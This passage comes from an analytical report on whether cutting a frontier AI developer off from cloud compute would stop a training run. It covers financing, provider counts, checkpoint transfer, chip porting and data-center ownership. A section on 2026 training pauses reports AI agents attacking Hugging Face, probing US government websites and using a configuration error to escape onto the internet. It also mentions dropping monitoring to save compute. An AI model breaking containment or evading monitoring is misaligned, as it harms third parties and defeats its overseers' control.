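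Financing is another constraint. CoreWeave and Nebius had both sold out their chips and were more than doubling in size each year when their share prices fell about 40% in a month (Sirois, 2026, *How These Growth Stories Became Cautionary Debt Tales*). A week later, *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) reported that CoreWeave had $41.6 billion of corporate debt and that neither company could meet demand. Nebius had to take a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier corporate bonds was on hold until after the US midterm elections (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Neoclouds Stack*).

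Musk wrote in October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies whose only business is AI data centers, and he predicted that some would fail and others would merge. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, but others expect similar trouble. Feeley argues that the chips lose value faster than neoclouds can repay the loans secured on them, and that companies with strong credit and their own power supply will buy up the rest at a discount. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026), a column on a Japanese trade site, cites a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will find it hard to stay independent.

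A neocloud that is short of cash might well take a customer that Amazon wouldn't, especially one that pays in advance. Its lenders might not like this, because if a government shut the developer down, the neocloud could struggle to repay its loans. Mergers would leave a refused developer with fewer companies to ask, though a merged company might have enough chips together for a frontier run even if neither of the original companies did.

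### What a shortage does to a refused customer

The owners of very large sites all seem to have filled them. Each of the five largest sites has at least one leading lab as a user, and some sites have a user before they have any chips. For example, Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI as the user of planned Stargate sites in Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin, where nothing was running yet.

Rental prices also reflect this squeeze, but only recently. A widely used index of H100 rental prices fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to Feeley. In 2026, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. If the two measures are comparable, an hour still cost much less than in 2023. A developer that lost its provider would have found a new one more easily in October 2025 than now, and the search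 could become easy again in 2027 if neoclouds fail and leave chips without customers.

The price alone would not stop a big lab. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is very roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate, a 90-day run would cost about $0.7 billion on 160,000 chips and about $2.2 billion on 500,000. Anthropic could afford to pay double, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A smaller developer like Reflection AI, which pays SpaceX $150 million a month, could not afford that.

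The refused customer's harder problem is that other customers have already contracted for the chips. Because of the same shortage, the provider loses little money by refusing, since it can rent the machines to the next company in the queue.

A cutoff leaves the total supply of chips unchanged. Suppose Amazon ends a developer's run on 160,000 chips and rents them to a company that was about to rent 160,000 from Oracle. The refused developer can then bid for Oracle's chips. If all chips were alike and providers sold to the highest bidder, a rich enough developer could always replace its lost chips by outbidding the customer willing to pay least. In practice, contracts run for years, Oracle has other customers waiting, and the chips that become free may be the wrong kind or in the wrong place. The developer may eventually get its chips, but only after a delay that nobody can calculate from published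 figures.

A lab with several suppliers might not need a new host. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If a supplier cut off a lab of that size from the 160,000 chips it was using for a training run, the lab could move the run to chips that had been handling customers' requests, provided that enough of them were in one place and belonged to a supplier still willing to serve the lab. The lab would lose revenue, and its customers would notice the reduced service.

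Losing a whole supplier is much worse for a developer than having one training run refused. The three Amazon sites where Anthropic is the listed user (New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland) had a combined capacity of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents on the latest available figures. Colossus 2 is the only single site known to have more, and Anthropic already rents part of it.

### The count

| Step | For 160,000 H100-equivalents | For 500,000 H100-equivalents |
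|---|---|---|
| Companies that own that many | At least ten | About seven |
| Have them at one site | Six, or up to ten with projected sites and DayOne's | Five, or six if Google can link its sites |
| Rent to outsiders | Five to nine | Four or five |
| Remain once one of them has refused | Four to eight | Three or four |
| Could free the chips within a few months | Two to eight | None to four |

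The last row is partly judgment. The biggest clouds should be able to host the smaller run on newly delivered chips. Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 160,000 is 8% of that. Amazon and Microsoft are also building at very large scale. If one of these three refuses a developer, the other two could probably find room by making another customer wait. The upper figure of eight is generous because it includes G42, whose site is for OpenAI, and Fluidstack, whose site's users are Anthropic and G42.

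The larger run could go to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX or perhaps Google, except whichever of them had refused it. None of them has an obviously empty block of 500,000 chips, so the host would have to move a customer like OpenAI or Anthropic, interrupt its own work, or use a building that it has probably promised to someone else. All except Oracle also develop large models themselves and might prefer to keep the chips.

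A developer repeating the largest known run could probably turn to between two and eight other companies, while a developer training at today's frontier could probably turn to between zero and four. The weakest assumption behind both ranges is that a provider could free up enough chips within a few months. Providers don't publish their spare capacity or the terms on which they could move existing customers. If those customers' contracts are firm, a run at today's frontier may have no host until a new building opens.

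## How long it takes to restart an interrupted run on other machines

Large training runs break down and restart often, so a developer that loses its provider already has a lot of practice restarting them. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped about every three hours over 54 days, or more than 400 times, according to *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster ways to save checkpoints. A single failed chip can halt the whole run because the others have to wait for it. *MoFa* (2025) describes the usual recovery, in which software finds the fault, isolates the bad machine and resumes from the last checkpoint.

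*PHOENIX* (2026) gives a simple way to work out what these stops cost. Let M be the average working time between failures, and C the average time that each failure costs, including the work the run has to repeat because it came after the last checkpoint. Then:

share of time spent training = M ÷ (M + C)

If a run works for three hours between failures and loses 20 minutes to each one, it makes progress for 180 of every 200 minutes, or 90% of the time. Newer methods reduce the lost time by swapping in a spare machine while the rest of the job stays loaded.

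After a cloud cutoff, the developer can't reload its checkpoint until it has a new cluster installed and tested. It also needs a copy of the checkpoint that the provider can't block access to, and a way to move that copy and the training data to the new cluster. It may have to adapt its software to different chips, and it has to check that the model is still learning as it was before.

### Keeping the checkpoint

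How much work a cutoff destroys depends on where the developer keeps copies of the run. *GoCkpt* reports that Google's PaLM training run saved a snapshot in its machines' memory every 10 minutes and full copies less often. Snapshots in memory help when one chip fails, but they are lost when the developer loses the cluster. Copies on the provider's disks last longer but are useless to a customer who can't log in. Only copies held elsewhere protect against a sudden lockout. A lab that sends one to another company every night loses at most a day of work.

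A lab that kept no copy of its checkpoints outside the cloud provider could lose all the progress from its run. If the lockout came on day 30 of a 90-day run on 160,000 chips, the lab would lose about $230 million of computing, at the earlier estimate of $2 per chip per hour. Storing a checkpoint elsewhere costs almost nothing by comparison.

Some developers already train on machines they expect to lose. Cloud providers rent out spare machines at discounts of 60–90% on condition that they can take them back at any time. *GoCkpt* cites a cluster of 64 such machines on which training failed 127 times in 24 hours. Saving progress often and resuming on other machines is therefore well established, at least on small clusters.

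### Copying the model and its data

A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model. To resume training, the developer also needs the state of the *optimizer*, the part of the software that decides how far to shift each weight. In a common arrangement, each weight takes 2 bytes, a more precise copy of it takes 4, and two running averages of past corrections take 4 each, which makes 14 bytes. A model with 1 trillion weights then has a checkpoint of 14 terabytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, the copy takes:

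14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

At the same speed, the checkpoint of a model ten times as large would take a little over three hours to transfer, and 200 terabytes of training data would take about 4.4 hours. A video-heavy dataset might reach 5 petabytes and take nearly five days, but the developer could start training on the first part while the rest arrived. Even on a connection a tenth as fast, 200 terabytes would take less than two days.

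Loading the copy onto the new cluster and restarting the run wouldn't delay a determined lab for long. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that each process loads its part of the checkpoint in tens of seconds. The chips must first set up communication with one another, which took up to 1,000 seconds on 2,048 chips. This setup takes longer on bigger clusters, so it might take hours at frontier scale if the software hasn't improved.

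### Finding machines that are ready

Getting new machines takes much longer, and only a few companies could host such a run at all. Several deals from 2026 give an idea of the wait. Anthropic leased Colossus 1 in May and expected access to the whole site "within the month". Reflection AI's deal with SpaceX became public in June, and its access began in July, according to Wccftech. Google's deal for around 110,000 of SpaceX's chips also became public in June but only started in October, according to Digital Citizen's *SpaceX signs massive Google compute deal*. In April, Anthropic (2026) said that an expanded agreement with Amazon would deliver meaningful new capacity within three months.

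The gap between announcement and access was therefore about one to four months. The full wait was longer, because the parties had already negotiated before the announcement. But none of these customers had just lost its machines in the middle of a run, and a customer that had would probably pay more and argue less about terms.

Colossus 1 was quick because the machines were already running. Installing new chips takes longer, and how much longer depends on the provider. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. Those times apply only if the data center is ready when the chips arrive. Buildings often aren't ready, and Fortune (2025) reported that construction delays had forced CoreWeave to lower its revenue forecast for that year.

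A refused customer might also find little capacity at CoreWeave, which has already sold out its chips. Fortune (2026) put the company's backlog of signed orders at $104 billion in August. CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts of power across 51 data centers, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. That averages less than 30 megawatts a site, about a tenth of Colossus 1. A frontier run would not fit in an average site, even if CoreWeave freed all of it.

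An existing customer of a cloud provider has already agreed contract terms, passed the provider's checks and connected its networks. CoreWeave (2026) says that the world's four leading model developers all rent from it, so each of them could skip these steps. But if one of the four lost its main supplier, it would have to compete with the other three for CoreWeave's chips.

### Colossus 1 and the trouble with mixed chips

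A developer in a hurry may have to accept a cluster that is poorly suited to training. Elon Musk's AI company bought Nvidia chips for its Colossus 1 cluster as they became available, so the cluster mixes roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which relays a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, the company was getting only 11% of its chips' theoretical performance. Meta and Google typically get 40% or more. A run that takes 90 days at 40% would take almost 11 months at 11%.

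Mirae Asset blamed the mixture of chips, because the fast GB200s have to wait for the slower H100s at every step. This does slow training, but the effect looks too small to explain the figure. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and a GB200 about two and a half times as fast, so the cluster is equivalent to around 250,000 H100s. If every chip slowed to the pace of an H100, the cluster would still match 220,000 H100s, a loss of 12%. The owner could avoid that loss by giving the GB200s more work, or it could leave them out and train on the other 200,000 chips, which are nearly equal in speed.

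Most of the shortfall must have had other causes. Besides the delays on its links to SpaceX's other data centers, Colossus 1 had an aging network, according to Constantin. The software may also have been poor. SpaceX trained models at Colossus 1 before moving that work to Colossus 2, so the site is usable for training, but inefficient. A developer refused cloud service might do well there if it had better engineers.

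Training on a mix of chips doesn't seem to make a model worse. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), researchers trained two small language models on chips from both companies and compared them with runs on one company's chips. Over 500 steps, the models' errors fell almost identically. The models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the test is weak evidence of how a much larger cluster would perform.

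Anthropic avoided the problem by planning to use Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers. Inference doesn't need as many chips working in sync, so a cluster that is bad for training can still be good for answering questions. A lab that loses its training cluster can therefore move its customers to whatever chips it can rent and train on the uniform chips that had been serving them, which is easier than finding a second frontier training cluster.

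### Moving to another kind of chip

If the replacement chips are the same model as the old ones, the software should need few changes. The developer mainly has to divide the checkpoint again, since it was saved in pieces that fit the old number of chips. But if the developer has been training on Nvidia chips, the only free capacity may be on chips from AMD, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Because Nvidia has long been in the lead, a lot of AI software is written for its hardware, down to the number of calculations that the chip groups together.

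*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved its production training from Nvidia's chips to AMD's. Much of the code could run on AMD's chips after automatic translation. AI agents fixed many of the remaining problems by compiling the code, reading the error messages and making changes until it built. When AMD had no equivalent of a specialized Nvidia library, the agents could write a substitute.

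Getting the code to run fast took more work. Nvidia's chips process threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so code written for the smaller group leaves part of an AMD chip unused. Meta's engineers also rewrote the matrix multiplication routines and changed how they split models across chips to use AMD's larger memory. Their best result was 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. On average, the AMD chips ended up 1% faster than Nvidia's B200, and Meta now trains on tens of thousands of the AMD chips.

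For an interrupted run, the speed of the direct port may matter more than the final speed. If the developer has 60 days of work left and its first version on AMD reaches two-thirds of full speed, the remaining work takes 90 days. The developer could start at once and improve the software as it goes, restarting from a checkpoint each time it has a better version, so the delay would probably be less than 30 days. But it couldn't use all of Meta's methods, because some of Meta's gains came from redesigning models around the new chips, and a half-trained model already has a fixed design.

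Most of the models in Meta's study recommend posts and advertisements. Zhang and colleagues consider these harder to move than language models, which do more uniform calculations. They say Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 AMD chips, but they leave those results for later. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes ZAYA1, a language model trained entirely on AMD hardware. Its developers wrote their own routines for several common operations, a system for recovering from faults and tools for reshaping checkpoints. They concluded that the hardware was ready for frontier training, although ZAYA1 is far smaller than a frontier model.

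AI agents can now port a small project to different chips in an afternoon. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. The agent needed a median of 1.88 hours per project, excluding waiting time, and about $10 of computing to run. Eight of the ten projects kept their original results, though people had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, software that should make porting easier still. In one test, the agent got a project running on TorchTPU with a 28-line launcher and no changes to the original files.

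The researchers chose experiments small enough to fit on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, while a frontier run depends on software that coordinates a hundred thousand chips or more. A lab would have far better engineers and could assign thousands of agents to the work, but it would also face problems that don't arise on a single chip.

A lab that uses several kinds of chip has already done this work. Anthropic said in April that it used more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that it ran its workloads on a range of chips. It has worked closely with Amazon since 2023, so the software it would need in an emergency took years to develop. Anthropic could still face delays if a particular model depended on features of one chip.

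### Checking that training continues as before

Software can run on new chips and still train a worse model. In one move that Sun and colleagues studied, the program finished without an error on four TPU chips and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. The probable cause was a change in the order of two steps. Training software often limits the size of each correction to the weights so that one odd batch of data can't do much damage. The original program combined the corrections from all 32 examples and then applied the limit. On four chips, each chip applied the limit to the corrections from its own eight examples before the program combined them. When the researchers asked what had gone wrong, the agent attributed the drop to the chips' number format, which a run on a single chip had already ruled out.

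Across the ten projects, 53 of 70 attempts failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. Many of these silent failures made training very slow, which a lab would notice quickly. Silent failures that change the calculation are riskier for the lab because the run appears to be working normally.

A developer with good records can catch most of them. It goes back to a checkpoint from before the interruption, repeats a few hundred steps on the new machines with the same data, and compares the errors with those in its old log. This would have worked almost immediately in the four-chip case, where by step 500 the faulty version was right 54% of the time, against 73% for the original. If each step of a frontier run takes 20 seconds, 500 steps take less than three hours.

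The comparison is harder to interpret than to run, because different chips round numbers differently and the results never match exactly. Somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Sun and colleagues told the agent to stop if the error differed by more than 5% or the accuracy moved by more than a point. The agent stopped seven times under this rule, and six were false alarms. A developer that sets the limit too low will waste days looking for faults that don't exist, but one that sets it too high may discover weeks later that it has to go back to an old checkpoint.

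### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No frontier lab seems to have published an account of moving a half-finished run to another company's machines. The closest case is OpenAI stopping and restarting its own training after its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused its latest models' *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

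OpenAI restored a limited ability to run code "fairly quickly", then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its new model, Astra, had yet to be moved to more secure systems.

The second pause was shorter. OpenAI announced it on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which traced the pause to a model that had used a configuration error to get onto the internet. In between, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they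 found. (Anthropic also paused some of its advanced training that summer, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported, so such stops are no longer unusual.)

OpenAI kept its chips, data and checkpoints throughout, and it spent most of the time on security. It restarted in September, six days after the announcement, which suggests that a lab can restart quickly if it still has everything it needs. The August statement suggests that moving can be slow even inside one company. Reinforcement learning requires sealed environments where the model can run code, along with tools, scoring systems and monitoring. A developer refused service would have to rebuild all of these on the new provider's machines, because the checkpoint contains none of them.

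A reckless developer could save time by restarting without the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, so leaving out monitoring would also save money for a lab that is short of chips. A cutoff could therefore lead a dangerous project to restart with weaker containment than before, which is a serious drawback if the project's main danger is that its AI might escape.

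### Best, middle and worst cases

The table below applies these figures to a 90-day run that loses its machines without notice on day 30. The lab on several clouds resembles Anthropic. It has software for more than one kind of chip, and other suppliers are still willing to serve it. The lab on one cloud has to find a new supplier. Times marked *s* come from published accounts, those marked *c* are calculated from the assumed sizes and speeds, and those marked *e* are estimates.

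| Step | Several clouds: best | Middle | Worst | One cloud: best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat work lost since the last outside copy | None (e) | 1 day (e) | 3 days (e) | None (e) | 1 week (e) | 30 days (e) |
| Copy the checkpoint and data | 19 minutes (c) | 5 hours (c) | 5 days (c) | 19 minutes (c) | 5 hours (c) | 5 days (c) |
| Find, contract and install the chips | 3 days (e) | 1 month (s) | 4 months (s) | 1 month (s) | 4 months (s) | 12 months (e) |
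| Adapt the software at full scale | 1 day (e) | 1 week (e) | 1 month (e) | 3 days (e) | 1 month (e) | 3 months (e) |
| Confirm that training continues as before | 1 day (e) | 3 days (e) | 2 weeks (e) | 1 day (e) | 1 week (e) | 2 weeks (e) |
| Total delay | 5 days | 6 weeks | 5½ months | 5 weeks | 5½ months | 16 months |

The totals leave out copying because the lab can do it while it looks for chips. Finding and installing the chips share a row because the published start dates cover both. The one-month figure comes from Anthropic's and Reflection AI's deals with SpaceX, and the four-month figure from Google's. The best cases assume that the lab has an up-to-date outside copy and that its data is already in place.

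In the best case, the lab on several clouds moves the run to chips that were serving its customers. In the worst case, the lab on one cloud has its only checkpoint stored with the old provider, and the new provider has to finish constructing a data center. Both problems would have to occur together to cause a 16-month delay, and the first is easy to prevent, so a delay that long seems unlikely for a well-run company.

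Waiting for chips takes up the largest part of every total. Better checkpoint software or faster porting would hardly change the middle cases, but a glut of chips could cut the middle case for a lab on one cloud from five and a half months to less than three. The software estimates are the least certain because they are based on projects much smaller than a frontier run and on Meta's work, which had no comparable deadline. They may also be too high now that AI agents do so much of the labs' programming.

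These are delays to the restart, and the finished model will be delayed further if the new cluster is slower. A lab can avoid some of the delay if it has advance notice. With 90 days' notice, as in the SpaceX lease, a lab on several clouds could complete every step of the middle case before it lost its old machines, while a lab on one cloud would still lose about two months.

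## Developers that own their data centers

A provider can cut a developer off only if the two are different companies. When Google trains a Gemini model, the developer is its AI division, Google DeepMind, and the provider is Google. Google's managers could stop the run, and a government could order them to, but no other company could end it by closing an account.

Meta and SpaceX are in nearly the same position. Meta owns most of its AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and rents some. SpaceX trains Grok at its own Colossus 2 site in Memphis. It got its data centers by absorbing Musk's AI company, xAI, which Epoch AI describes as the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used.

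Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceX had about 3.2 million, or 52%, of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five best-equipped labs were using in December 2025. Outside providers could therefore have cut off a little under half, plus whatever Meta was renting. They could probably cut off a larger share now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry and SpaceX has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also seemed to be ahead of Google DeepMind at getting AI agents to write software when Epoch AI compared the labs in May 2026, so a cutoff can still reach some of the most advanced projects.

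### OpenAI and Anthropic are still tenants

In early 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI originally planned to own the sites, but lenders would not finance construction on that scale by a company that had yet to make a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. OpenAI now prefers long leases, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers* reports, citing the Financial Times.

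OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls this approach "partner-centric" and says that no company could build so much alone. It also says that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its flagship Stargate site in Abilene, which runs on Oracle's cloud. Oracle could therefore have shut down that training run.

OpenAI may have more control at its next big site. In August 2026, it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate the campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would control the equipment inside, according to *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (The News International, 2026), which relayed earlier reporting on the talks. SB Energy would then have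 no cloud account to suspend, but it could still lock OpenAI out of the buildings.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Under its new approach, Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and another company runs them in buildings dedicated to Anthropic. The first such building opened in 2026. Forlini reported that Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its spending on compute.

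More such buildings are planned. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. In August 2026, it helped set up Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop sites and lease them to Anthropic. The owners of Theseus will be GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and funds managed by the Australian financial group Macquarie, according to a press release from Macquarie (2026). Anthropic has also held early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt of capacity directly from another developer, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

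Anthropic Direct removes the cloud provider but involves several other companies. At Lake Mariner in New York, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings and rent them to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. AI XPV Platform borrows money to buy the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The chips are Google's TPUs, and if Fluidstack stops paying its rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors, but Google is a competitor that designed these chips and guarantees part of the rent.

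### What ownership costs

The industry measures large data centers by the electricity they can draw. The Ohio campus could cost at least $500 billion at current prices, The News International reported, which is $50 billion per gigawatt. For Anthropic's data centers, investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems and lent $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. Chips and buildings together therefore took a similar amount, about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, plus some of the owners' own money.

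At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts of data centers, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the two runs considered earlier would need clusters costing:

160,000 ÷ 900,000 × $50 billion ≈ $9 billion

500,000 ÷ 900,000 × $50 billion ≈ $28 billion

Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the real prices are probably lower, but each cluster still costs about 13 times as much as renting the same capacity for 90 days. A company that trains and serves models all year can spread that cost over several years. A project trying to finish one dangerous model would pay mostly for protection against a cutoff.

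Building also takes time. xAI said that it built Colossus 1's original cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an existing factory building. Anthropic opened its first dedicated building less than a year after announcing its $50 billion plan, and it generally orders compute 12 to 18 months before needing it, according to Global Data Center Hub. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts should start running in 2028, 16 to 28 months after OpenAI signed the lease, and construction will continue until 2032.

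Getting power causes much of the wait. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, OpenAI decided that it could build giant sites quickly only by building its own power plants, but this has not made Stargate faster than its competitors. In Ohio, SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. A site also needs permits and a grid connection, and Epoch AI points out that land that already has them is worth far more to a builder than an empty field. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's projects with Fluidstack use several developers, who can work on different sites at the same time.

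A developer that starts building a data center after a cutoff would probably wait a year or more to use it, unless it could buy a site that already had power. In most cases, it would do better to look for another cloud provider. Owning data centers protects developers that began building them long before any provider cut them off.

Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for such clusters, as can a government that wants its own AI program. It's less clear whether a lab with large revenue but no other business can. Lenders refused OpenAI, yet investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildout, which Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to delay the leading labs soon. But the money went to companies that own the buildings and chips, and Google or Broadcom guaranteed most of it.

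Smaller developers don't have this option. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $1.8 billion a year in rent, and a cluster of 160,000 chips would cost as much as five years of those payments.

### What an owner still needs from others

A developer that owns its data centers still needs suppliers, and some of them could interrupt its work. Most of the full contracts are private, so the last column of this table describes the usual arrangement.

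| What the owner needs | If someone withdraws it, the current run | The next run | Who may withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Continues | Shrinks or waits | The chipmaker, for orders it has not yet accepted |
| Repairs and spare parts | Slows a little | Slows more | The chipmaker, when a service contract allows it |
| Software updates | Continues | May not work well on newer chips | The chipmaker |
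| Electricity | Stops at once | Cannot start | The utility or plant owner, for unpaid bills or in an emergency |
| A leased building | Stops if the landlord shuts the lab out | Needs another building | The landlord, usually after a default |
| Borrowed money | Continues until lenders take the machines | May lose its funding | Lenders, usually after a default |
| Permission from the state | Stops | Cannot start | The government, within its legal powers |

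Chipmakers can do little about a training run that is already under way, but they have a lot of influence over the next one. Anthropic's investors are releasing the money for its TPU systems in about 16 stages, over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If deliveries stopped halfway, Anthropic would have about half of the planned cluster and could keep using it. Anthropic secures buildings first and most of the chips later, which leaves it vulnerable if a chipmaker refuses to supply it. But it can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier could keep the buildings empty for long.

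Withholding repairs would work slowly. Suppose 1% of an owner's chips fail each month and nobody replaces them. A training run with 60 days left would finish with 98% of its chips, and an owner with spares would lose less. Installed software generally keeps working without updates. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch.

Chipmakers may also have financial reasons to keep their customers running. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site, with up to $105 billion at stake if SB Energy has to sell, according to Deutscher, who cites the Wall Street Journal. Broadcom could owe as much as $29 billion if Anthropic stops paying for its TPU systems. Either company might still refuse a customer it considered dangerous, but it would risk these losses as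 well as the lost sale.

Cutting off electricity could be the fastest way to stop a run. An on-site power plant makes a lab less dependent on the grid, but someone has to supply the fuel, and the lab may not own the plant. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will run on dedicated gas plants, under power and data center agreements that can last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic's long-term commitment to pay gives the plants' owners a good reason to keep supplying power.

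Landlords and lenders mostly want to be paid, and under the terms that Epoch AI describes, the guarantors can step in only after a missed payment. If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Anthropic might default quite soon if it lost its income. Its amended prospectus shows $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is almost $6 billion a month, but its revenue in the second quarter averaged less than $4 billion a month. A government that stopped Anthropic from selling its models could therefore make it very hard for the company to keep its machines. But seizing and selling equipment takes time, and a run with a few weeks left might finish first.

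Even the companies that count as owners share ownership of some of their data centers. Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company controls them, without strict legal criteria, and notes that outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centers. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the company behind Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20%, according to *OpenAI's $665 billion commitment*, a post by Vested Finance on an investors' forum. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet. Even if owning 80% of a campus let an investor shut it down, the investor would lose the rent it had invested for by locking Meta out.

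### Large sites are easy to find

Owning a data center may make a developer easier for a government to stop. A site big enough for frontier training is very hard to hide, so a court would know where to send an order. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, for example, describes a site still under construction, lists Oracle as the owner of its chips and OpenAI as their user, and projects that it will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. A campus in Ohio is on federal land, and OpenAI expects it to employ 35,000 people during construction.

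A developer that owns its data center would also find it hard to move elsewhere. If a government shut down Colossus 2, SpaceX would lose the use of nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents and would have to look for machines to rent.

A government can easily find a data center that a developer owns, but it may not know what the developer is training there. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but not whether a training run is dangerous. The developer holds the usage records, so officials would need the inspections or whistleblowers that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

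An order to close one site would also do less to stop a project at Google, which has many sites. Google could move the project's checkpoint to another of its own data centers without asking an outside provider, although its largest known site is much smaller than Colossus 2. To stop the project, the order would have to cover all of Google's sites, including any abroad.

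## Renting abroad and from Chinese clouds

If American providers refuse a developer, it can try to rent machines in another country. Whether the US can still cut off its access there depends mostly on who runs the data center and who supplied the chips.

American companies run many data centers abroad. For example, Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have a cluster in Johor, Malaysia. The US government has authority over American companies wherever their machines are, and the host country can close the data centers. Moving to these sites helps a developer that a single provider has refused, but not a developer that the US government has ordered every American company to drop.

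A foreign-owned cloud with American-designed chips is subject first to its own government's authority. The US government can't close a customer's account there, but it can stop the cloud from getting more chips, which matters a lot to a business that has to keep replacing them. Only the Chinese government can order a Chinese cloud to cut off a customer. The US can limit that cloud's supply of American chips, but it has little control over machines that use Huawei chips.

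### China's compute

Epoch AI's estimate that China has just over 5% of the world's AI compute covers only chips that Chinese companies own, and leaves out rented and smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count everything that Chinese companies could use around the end of 2025:

| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
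| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

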